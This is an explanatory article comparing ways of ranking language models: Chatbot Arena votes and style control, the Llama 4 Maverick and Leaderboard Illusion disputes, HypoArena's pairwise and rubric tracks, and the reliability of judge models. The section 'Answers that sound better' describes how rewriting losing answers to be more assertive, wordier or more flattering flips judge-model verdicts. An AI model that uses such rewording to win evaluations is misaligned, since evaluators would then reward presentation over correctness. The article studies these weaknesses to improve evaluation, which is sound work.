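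If half of the 43-point bonus for length is a reward for useful content, style control would subtract about 22 points too many from a model whose answers are one standard deviation longer than its rivals'. That is about as large as the 21-point gap between first and fifth place in the text ranking of November 2026.

Maia Polo and colleagues ran an experiment that shows how easily a regression can attribute a penalty to the wrong feature. They told GPT-4o mini to give lower scores to answers with headings, then used Bridge to find out which features lowered its scores. The coefficient for headings changed from −0.36 to −1.01, but the one for lists changed from −0.17 to −3.06. GPT-4o mini may have lowered scores for lists as well, or the regression may have attributed part of the penalty for headings to lists, because answers with headings usually contain lists. Either way, a researcher who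 saw only the coefficients would have concluded that the instruction was about lists.

When the researchers instead subtracted a penalty for one feature directly from the judge's hidden number, Bridge recovered the penalty exactly. The arithmetic is therefore sound, but its conclusions depend on whether the formula includes the right features.

Controlled tests like those with padded answers would avoid the problem. LMSYS said in 2024 that it hoped to run randomised trials on length and formatting.

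### Llama 4 Maverick

In April 2025 Meta reached second place in Chatbot Arena by tailoring a model to the voters. It entered a version of its new Llama 4 Maverick that was "optimized for conversationality", as 404 Media reports in *Researchers Say the Most Popular Tool for Grading AIs Unfairly Favors Meta*. Meta released a different version to the public.

The arena published more than 2,000 of the experimental version's comparisons and added the public version to the site. It said Meta "should have made it clearer" that it had customised the model to suit human preference (quoted in Willison, 2025), and promised to change the arena's rules.

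The experimental version did well for months. It came ninth, 57 points behind Gemini 2.5 Pro, in an ordinary Bradley–Terry fit to votes from April to July 2025, which LMArena published as an example for its code. It was among the models that fell when the arena controlled for emoji and tone, so these probably explain part of its success. Still, people did prefer its answers, and the deception was that they could not get the same model afterwards.

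### The Leaderboard Illusion

Three weeks later a group of researchers, many of them at the AI company Cohere, raised a separate objection in *The Leaderboard Illusion*. Maverick had made people ask whether votes reward the right things, while the paper is mainly about whether all companies get the same chances. Voters might still be swayed by emoji even if every company had equal chances, and a company with 27 entries would still have an advantage over a company with one even if voters cared only about accuracy.

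The study covers about two million comparisons and 243 models from 42 providers, between January 2024 and April 2025. Its main findings are:

- Meta tested 27 private versions in a single month before it released Llama 4. Companies could choose which version to publish and keep the other scores to themselves.
- Google's models received an estimated 19.2% of all the data and OpenAI's 20.4%, while 83 models with public weights shared 29.7%.
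- The arena had stopped showing 205 of the 243 models without an announcement, and 64% of these were open models. Only 47 models were on its official list of removals.

The study discloses that Cohere's models compete in the arena. Cohere began investigating after it noticed that one of its models appeared less often than commercial rivals.

#### How much luck is in the best of 50?

Picking the best of many versions raises a score even if the versions are identical, because some get lucky votes. *The Leaderboard Illusion* included a simulation in which testing 20 versions raised the best score by about 100 points. *Feedback on Figure 7*, a technical note that accompanied the arena's reply, objects that the simulation drew scores from a bell curve of arbitrary width. LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* puts the gain at about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes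 each.

A rough calculation supports the arena. After 3,000 votes, luck typically moves a rating by about 6 points. The highest-rated of 50 identical models will on average be 2.25 times that amount above its true rating, or about 14 points. For the best of 20 versions to gain 100 points, ratings would have to vary by about 53 points between versions, far more than luck can explain. The gain also fades as the published model collects new votes.

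But a company's versions are usually not identical. If 27 versions really differ in how much voters like them, with a standard deviation of 20 points, the best will be about 40 points above the average, and new votes won't remove that lead. LMArena considers this a benefit because it thinks a benchmark should help companies find their best model. Willison (2025), in *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena*, thought that the arena's first replies missed the point about picking the best version. When the versions really differ, the rating is accurate as long as the company releases the version it tested. Whether the 40 points are an improvement for users depends on what the voters were rewarding, so the two objections are connected here.

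#### What else the two sides dispute

LMArena complained that the critics put the share of open models at 8.8%, and said the true figure was 40.9%. Most of the gap comes from how "open" is defined. The published study reports 8.9% for fully open-source models and 29.7% for models with only public weights, or 38.6% together.

The critics also trained a model on arena data, which raised its win rate from 23.5% to 49.9%. LMArena points out that this win rate was measured on Arena-Hard, where a language model is the judge, so the result does not show how much such training would help with human voters.

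LMArena says any company may test as many versions as the site has room for, and that it had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere since January 2025, more than for OpenAI or xAI. The Cohere count is weaker evidence of open access than it seems, because Cohere had submitted private versions as part of its investigation and had done no private testing before that.

LMArena says it shows the best models more often, whoever made them, to give visitors better answers. Fewer votes make a Bradley–Terry rating less certain but do not push it up or down. The greater advantage of appearing often is that companies can learn from the questions and votes. Removing models is more likely to distort the ratings, because a model that left a year ago has faced different questions and rivals from one that is still there.

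Arena has since dealt with some of this. In July 2025 it began to give less weight to very frequent comparisons, which widened the margins of error. It also labels models tested before release "preliminary". But it has not met the critics' main demand, to publish every score, including those of private versions. According to Arena's *FAQ*, a codenamed model still joins the public ranking only if it meets the company's own criteria for release, so a company can still discard versions that do badly without publishing their scores.

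### Whose questions count

Even with equal access and careful voters, the overall ranking depends on what visitors ask. In *Who Defines "Best"?* (2026), Jung, Lee and colleagues sorted 135,634 votes on 53 models by topic. About 30% of the prompts were about programming and AI. More than 1,000 were just greetings, and visitors still picked a winner in 79% of those cases. In another 205, visitors asked how many times the letter r occurs in "strawberry".

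Arena removes surplus copies of the most frequent questions, which eliminates about 10% of all votes. It checks only for identical wording, so reworded versions of the strawberry question probably remain.

Jung and colleagues ranked the models separately for each of 53 mid-level topics and compared each ranking with the overall one. The rank correlation (Spearman's rho) was above 0.93 for home maintenance and for servers and storage. It was 0.76 for simple questions, 0.70 for the visible part of websites, and 0.60 for data processing and analysis. None of the eight Claude models was in the overall top 20, but three were in the top five for data processing.

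Some of these differences are noise. An average topic has only about 70 decisive votes per model, so each win rate has a typical error of about 6 percentage points. Jung and colleagues also ranked models by win rate within each topic, which ignores the strength of their opponents. But luck can't explain the largest shift, MiniMax-M1's move from 19th overall to first in maths, where it won 138 comparisons and lost 30.

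Jung and colleagues built an interface in which users choose topics, weight them and see a new ranking. Suppose model A wins 60% of its comparisons on coding and 45% on history, while model B wins 50% and 55%. A leads by 57% to 51% if coding counts for 80% of the score, but B leads by 54% to 48% if history does. In the usual arena ranking, the mix of visitors determines these weights.

Ten people who work with AI models tried the interface in 45-minute interviews. It helped them look beyond the overall ranking and read it more critically, but ten interviews cannot show whether they later chose better models. Arena itself has offered rankings for eight occupational fields since November 2025, and one for the 5.5% of questions that are expert-level.

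The same study tested whether voters recognise a correct answer. It used 2,143 pairs of answers to maths questions where GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash agreed on which answers were right. When only one answer was right, voters chose it 74% of the time. When both were right, voters still picked a winner 56% of the time. Of these winners, 50% were notable for being concise and 48% for giving extra explanation.

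A 26% failure rate is bad for questions with a definite answer, although some of those votes may have been ties. Voters made mistakes mostly on complicated formulas and precise calculations, such as taxes and discounts. Still, a 74% win rate corresponds to a lead of about 180 points, roughly four times the bonus for an answer one standard deviation longer. The comparison is rough because the figures come from different years and questions, but it suggests that correctness counts for much more than length when voters can check it.

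### The case for votes

Arena voters ask their own questions, so they know what they wanted and can often tell whether they got it. Their questions also cover more ground than any fixed set of 80 or 500. LMArena counted more than 100 languages in its votes from mid-2025, with English making up slightly more than half. New questions arrive every day, which makes it harder for a company to prepare for them than for a published test. Singh, Nan and colleagues criticized the arena in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, but they said in their conference slides that large-scale evaluation by users can provide a valuable signal if it is done right.

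Style can also make an answer more useful. Headings help a reader find one step in a long set of instructions, and a correct proof is little use to a student who cannot follow it. A style-controlled rating estimates which model would win if both answers had the same length and formatting, but users get each answer with its style included. The uncontrolled rating is the better guide for someone who will use a chatbot with its default style, while a developer who plans to specify the length and formatting of its answers will learn more from the controlled one.

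## HypoArena: one judge, six qualities, two methods

Arena votes usually come from people and rubric scores from judge models, so when the two rankings differ, the cause may be the judges rather than the method. *Before the Action* (Zhong, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) used one judge model, Seed 2.0 Pro, for both methods. The judge compared and scored the same answers using the same six dimensions. The paper's benchmark, HypoArena, appeared in July 2026 and tests 15 models on 988 cases.

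In HypoArena, a model reads several pages of facts about an unsolved problem and proposes hypotheses worth investigating, rather than answering ordinary chat prompts. In a safety case, for example, it gets the timeline of an accident, the instrument readings and the maintenance history, but not the cause. The cases come from accident reports, company filings, write-ups of server failures, and research papers in biomedicine, machine learning and social science. GPT-5.4 rewrote each document to remove its conclusions. It also extracted hypotheses from the full document, and these compete anonymously as a sixteenth entry, the "reference". The ideas in the reference therefore come from human experts, but the wording comes from GPT-5.4.

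Each of the 625 scientific cases requires one hypothesis and a plan for testing it. The other 363, on finance, IT failures and accidents, allow any number of hypotheses, each with supporting evidence.

### Two tracks

Three of the six qualities apply to each hypothesis: whether the facts support it (grounding), whether it goes beyond restating them (insight), and how well the evidence or test plan backs it up (justification). The other three apply to the whole set: how wide a range it covers (breadth), whether the hypotheses really differ (distinctness), and whether an investigator could use them (utility).

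In the pairwise track, the judge compares two models' answers to the same case and chooses one of five verdicts, from "A significantly better" through a tie to "B significantly better". Model A receives 1, 0.75, 0.5, 0.25 or 0 points, respectively. The judge then repeats the comparison with the answers in the opposite order, and the two scores are averaged. For example, if A is judged significantly better in one order and tied in the other, it gets 0.75.

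The ratings come from a version of the Bradley–Terry model that Roger Davidson published in 1970, which treats a tie as a separate outcome instead of half a win. If models $i$ and $j$ have strengths $\pi_i$ and $\pi_j$, the probabilities are

$$P(i \text{ wins}) = \frac{\pi_i}{\pi_i + \pi_j + \theta\sqrt{\pi_i \pi_j}}, \qquad P(\text{tie}) = \frac{\theta\sqrt{\pi_i \pi_j}}{\pi_i + \pi_j + \theta\sqrt{\pi_i \pi_j}}$$

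The fit estimates the models' strengths and $\theta$, which sets how common ties are. With $\theta = 1$, two equally strong models tie a third of the time. If one is four times as strong as the other, it wins 57% of the time, ties 29% and loses 14%.

In the scoring track, the judge gives each dimension a score from 1 to 5. For an answer with $K$ hypotheses, let $g_k$, $l_k$ and $j_k$ be the scores of hypothesis $k$ for grounding, insight and justification, and $b$, $d$ and $u$ the set's scores for breadth, distinctness and utility. The overall score is

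$$S = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{g_k + l_k + j_k}{3} + \frac{b + d + u}{3}\right)$$

Each dimension therefore counts for a sixth of the score. The scientific cases have only one hypothesis, so their score is the mean of the first three dimensions.

Apart from comparing versus scoring, the two tracks also differ in what they reward. The pairwise prompt tells the judge to prefer a few well-grounded hypotheses to many loose ones, and to look for each answer's weakest hypothesis. The scoring formula rewards breadth and averages the hypotheses' scores, so one weak hypothesis among five has a limited effect on the result.

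### The same judge, two rankings

The table shows ratings and scores averaged over the six domains. The rankings by score exclude the models' results with extra analysis tools, which Zhong and colleagues tested separately.

| Model | Arena rating | Place by rating | Mean score | Place by score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1654 | 1 | 4.69 | 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1653 | 2 | 4.61 | 4 |
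| GPT-5.4 | 1631 | 3 | 4.73 | 2 |
| Reference | 1591 | 4 | 4.85 | 1 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 1583 | 5 | 4.59 | 5 |
| GLM-5.1 | 1582 | 6 | 4.56 | 6 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 1535 | 7 | 4.36 | 11 |
| Qwen 3.6 Max | 1509 | 8 | 4.51 | 7 |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 1499 | 9 | 4.38 | 10 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 1485 | 10 | 4.24 | 13 |
| GLM-5 | 1464 | 11 | 4.44 | 9 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 1424 | 12 | 4.24 | 14 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 1422 | 13 | 4.46 | 8 |
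| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1394 | 14 | 4.29 | 12 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1346 | 15 | 4.13 | 15 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 1290 | 16 | 4.08 | 16 |

Both methods put the same six entries at the top and the same two at the bottom. Within single domains, Kendall's tau between the two rankings was 0.52 to 0.82, so about 76% to 91% of pairs of entries were in the same order in both.

Changing the judge had less effect than that. Zhong and colleagues repeated the pairwise track with a second judge model, MiMo V2 Pro, and the two judges' rankings had a tau of 0.75 to 0.90, depending on the domain. The judges agreed on only 66% of individual comparisons, but their disagreements mostly averaged out in the rankings. Nobody repeated the scoring track with a second judge.

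The reference is the most puzzling case. In finance, the judge, Seed 2.0 Pro, gave the reference an average score of 4.95 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 an average of 4.54, yet in direct comparisons it rated Sonnet 108 points above the reference. Score compression doesn't explain this reversal, because it can only hide a difference. The two methods' different instructions may be responsible, or the judge may detect differences side by side that it misses when scoring one answer at a time.

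Scoring each quality separately did show a difference that the arena ratings didn't. In finance, Kimi K2.5 and Gemini 3 Flash had almost the same arena rating (1266 and 1251), but Kimi scored higher for grounding (4.52 to 3.70) and lower for insight (3.09 to 3.45). Kimi kept to the facts but added little, while Gemini offered more insight with less support, and an investigator might well prefer one weakness to the other.

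### 430 times what?

In the scientific domains, 95% to 98% of the rubric scores were 4 or higher. Zhong and colleagues report that the spread in models' arena ratings was 345 to 490 points, depending on the domain, while the spread in their rubric scores was less than one point. They call this a compression of 430 to 725 times.

That figure divides rating points by rubric points, which are different units, so the comparison isn't meaningful whatever units are chosen. In biomedicine, the ratings range over 345 points and the scores over 0.80, and 345 divided by 0.80 is about 430. If the judge had made the same judgements on a scale from 1,000 to 5,000, the result would have been 0.43. Assuming HypoArena uses the chess scale, writing the ratings on the small scale around zero would turn "430 to 725 times" into about 2.5 to 4.2 times.

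A narrow range of average scores can still separate models if each average is precise enough. Zhong and colleagues give no margins of error for either track, but we can roughly estimate them for the scores. If a model's score varies from case to case with a standard deviation of half a point, the difference between two models' averages has a 95% margin of error of about 0.05 points. More than 100 of the 120 pairs of models in the table are further apart than that.

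However, this calculation only covers the luck of which cases are in the test. Another judge might also have different favourites, and more cases do not reduce that error. Anand (2026), in *Ask Which, Not How Good*, measured it with 350,000 judgements of answers from 42 systems (14 models, each with three different prompts). Let $V_m$ be the variance of the systems' true scores and $V_{mj}$ the variance that arises because judges favour different systems. With one judge and unlimited questions, the reliability of the scores rises only to

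$$\frac{V_m}{V_m + V_{mj}}$$

On MT-Bench questions, this ceiling was 0.600 for a mixed panel of nine judges and 0.798 for the six current ones. A reliability of 0.8 is a common minimum.

With a single judge from Anand's mixed panel and all 805 AlpacaEval questions, the smallest detectable difference was 0.41 points on a scale from 0 to 5, or about 0.33 on HypoArena's scale. If the same limit applied to HypoArena, only about a third of the pairs in the table would be far enough apart to distinguish. The tasks and judges differ, so the limit may not carry over, but it suggests that a second judge would have improved the scoring track more than another thousand cases.

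Anand also tried pairwise comparison, with 12 systems, 24 questions and four judges. The judges disagreed much less about which systems were better, and the ceiling rose to 0.986. Anand argues that even the low end of the uncertainty range, 0.824 without the oldest models, is above every pointwise ceiling. This is true for MT-Bench, but with the six current judges, the pointwise ceiling reached 0.918 on Arena-Hard questions and 0.929 on questions chosen to separate models. Pairwise comparison is probably more reliable across judges, but the experiment is too small to show by how much.

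Rubric design also matters. When Anand replaced a general 0-to-5 rubric with MT-Bench's own prompt, 1-to-10 scale and reference answers, the ceiling on the same questions rose from 0.623 to 0.798. The number of judges needed to reach a reliability of 0.8 with 30 questions fell from 18 to 3.

### Ties that hide a preference

The best evidence that compression loses information comes from single pairs of answers. Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, had GPT-5 score answers to Chatbot Arena prompts from 0 to 100. It used only about 20 different values. GPT-5 then compared 7,000 pairs of the same answers directly:

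| Method | Ties | Agreement with reference labels, no ties | Agreement, ties as half right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate scores | 59.8% | 75.2% | 60.5% |
| Direct comparison | 3.9% | 81.1% | 80.6% |

GPT-5 gave both answers the same score in 3,662 pairs where the reference labels favoured one. When it compared these pairs directly, it nearly always picked a winner, and 78.5% of its choices matched the labels. It could evidently tell many of these answers apart, even though it had scored them equally.

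The reference labels are scores that came with the dataset, not visitors' votes, and 500 of the pairs included a deliberately unhelpful answer, which made them easy to judge. Landesberg also limits the conclusion to choosing the best answer to a given prompt. Coarse scores can still give a usable ranking of models over thousands of prompts, because a slightly better model will get the next higher score a little more often.

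A judge that almost always picks a winner is useful when most pairs of answers differ in quality, but misleading when most do not, as in Tripathi and colleagues' test of equally good answers.

### Answers that sound better

A wide spread of ratings is also no advantage if part of it reflects style. When Tripathi and colleagues rewrote losing answers, the changes shifted comparisons much more easily than scores, though the details make this result weaker in some ways and stronger in others than it first appears.

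The three kinds of rewriting had almost identical effects on pairwise verdicts. Making the answer more assertive flipped 35.5% of them, making it wordier 35.2% and making it more flattering 34.9%. If the judges had a particular weakness for confidence or flattery, the figures would probably differ more. The study reports no neutral rewrite for comparison, so rewording alone, or accidental improvements by the rewriting model, may have caused some of the flips. Coarse scores are also harder to flip. A judge that gave every answer a 5 would never change its preference, but its scores would be useless.

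A second experiment addresses part of this objection. Tripathi and colleagues took answers that broke one, two or three formatting instructions, made them more assertive, and paired them with answers that followed all the instructions. In direct comparisons, the two larger judges now often preferred the assertive answer, especially when it broke only one or two instructions. When they scored the answers separately, they still recognised the better one about as often as before. Insensitivity can't explain this result, because an insensitive judge would have missed the broken instructions too.

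To show how this could affect a ranking, they also made the answers of the three lowest-ranked MT-Bench models more assertive and had Llama 3.3 70B judge them again. Models such as Alpaca-13B and LLaMA-13B rose considerably in the ranking from comparisons, while the ranking from scores changed less. All four judges in the study were open-weight models from 2024, and none reasoned at length before its verdict, so current judges may do better.

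HypoArena's pairwise prompt includes a warning that length is not quality, but such warnings had little effect in earlier tests. Zhong and colleagues did not rewrite any answers to test whether confident wording raised a model's rating. Part of the 364-point gap between first and last place could therefore come from presentation.

### What the experts checked

For HypoArena, two or three experts from each of biomedicine, finance and social science compared a total of 1,500 pairs of answers, and Seed 2.0 Pro judged the same pairs. The experts' overall ranking and Seed 2.0 Pro's had a tau of 0.90, which means about 95% of the pairs of models were in the same order in both. Tau was 0.97 in finance, 0.85 in social science and 0.53 in biomedicine.

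The low figure for biomedicine may be mostly noise. The experts' published win rates in that field include 90.9% and 5.9%, which are consistent with 10 wins out of 11 and 1 out of 17. If most models had so few decisive comparisons, each win rate would have a typical error of 10 to 15 percentage points, and the order in the middle of the table would be largely due to chance. The experts and the judge agreed on the top three models.

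The high figure for finance shows that the experts agreed with the judge about the sampled answers, but the sample does not seem to represent the full leaderboard well. In the sample, both the experts and the judge ranked DeepSeek V4 Pro last of 16 in finance, but on the full leaderboard the same judge ranked it seventh. Qwen 3.6 Max came second in the sample and ninth on the leaderboard. For the 15 models on both lists, the judge's two finance rankings have a tau of only about 0.5.

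Zhong and colleagues recommend pairwise comparison for ranking and scores for diagnosis, which is reasonable given the wider spread and the agreement with experts. But they tested only the pairwise judgments against the experts, so the study doesn't show which method is closer to expert opinion. They could easily test the scores too, by counting how often, across the 1,500 pairs, the experts preferred the answer that Seed 2.0 Pro had scored higher. Even this test would slightly favour the pairwise track, since the experts also gave their opinions as comparisons.

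### Combining the two

Some researchers try to combine the advantages of both methods. In *The Comparative Trap*, Jeong, Park and colleagues (2024) found that direct comparison strengthens judges' preference for wordy and authoritative answers. Their remedy, PREPAIR, adds a separate assessment of each answer to the comparison. It did better than ordinary comparison on LLMBar's tricky pairs and better than pointwise scoring on MT-Bench.

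A more ambitious method from the AI company Cohere combines Bradley–Terry ratings with a rubric of pass-or-fail criteria. *Rubric-Calibrated Preferences* (Schmidt, Crisostomi and colleagues, 2026) tests it on the relevance of documents in search results, not on chatbot answers.

Bradley–Terry ratings are relative here too, so the best documents from two searches can have the same rating even if one answers the question and the other is only on the right topic.

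Schmidt and colleagues therefore collect two kinds of judgement. A judge model first scores documents in groups of ten, and a Bradley–Terry fit uses only the differences between these scores to give each document a rating. The judge then answers five increasingly difficult yes-or-no questions about each document, from whether it is on topic to whether it treats the subject in depth.

To connect the two, they use item response theory, a statistical method from educational testing. It estimates how able each test-taker is and how hard each question is from the pattern of right and wrong answers. Here the documents take the test and the criteria are the questions. If document $i$ has the Bradley–Terry rating $r_i$ in search $q$, its chance of passing criterion $c$ is

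$$P(\text{pass}) = \sigma\big(\gamma_c\,(t_q r_i + a_q - \beta_c)\big)$$

Here $\sigma$ turns a number into a probability, as in Bridge. A criterion's difficulty $\beta_c$ and sharpness $\gamma_c$ are the same for every search. Each search has its own shift $a_q$ and stretch $t_q$, fitted so that its ratings match the pattern of passes and failures. The calibrated score is $t_q r_i + a_q$.

With the published values, a document whose calibrated score is 0.71 has a 98% chance of being judged on topic, a 50% chance of being judged a direct answer and a 9% chance of being judged thorough, whatever the search.

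Schmidt and colleagues compared the results with 7,080 grades from 46 paid annotators who did not see the scores. Calibration raised the correlation between a search's average rating and its average human grade from 0.538 to 0.795. They also used the new method and the usual relevance labels to choose the better of two search systems. In the 185 cases where only one of the two agreed with the annotators, it was the new method 72.4% of the time (chance would give about 53%). The annotators' questions were deliberately similar to the rubric, which probably increased the agreement. Cohere sells two of the 14 search systems in the study.

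The rubric accounts for most of the improvement in telling search systems apart, since it separated about as many pairs of systems on its own as it did with the comparisons. The comparisons mainly ordered documents that had passed the same criteria. Other language models strongly preferred the resulting lists, but the study did not have people choose between the two versions.

The calibration also does not correct biases in the comparisons. It puts their results on an absolute scale but never changes the order of documents within a search. If the judge prefers an assertive document to a more accurate one, the assertive one still ranks higher, even if it fails more criteria.

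Schmidt and colleagues suggest using the same approach for chatbot arenas, with prompts in place of searches and answers in place of documents. This could show whether the winning answer to a prompt was any good. But the criteria have to be the same for every prompt, because they connect the scales. Checklists written for one question, like most of HealthBench's, would not work. An arena would need general criteria that suit both a proof and a condolence letter.
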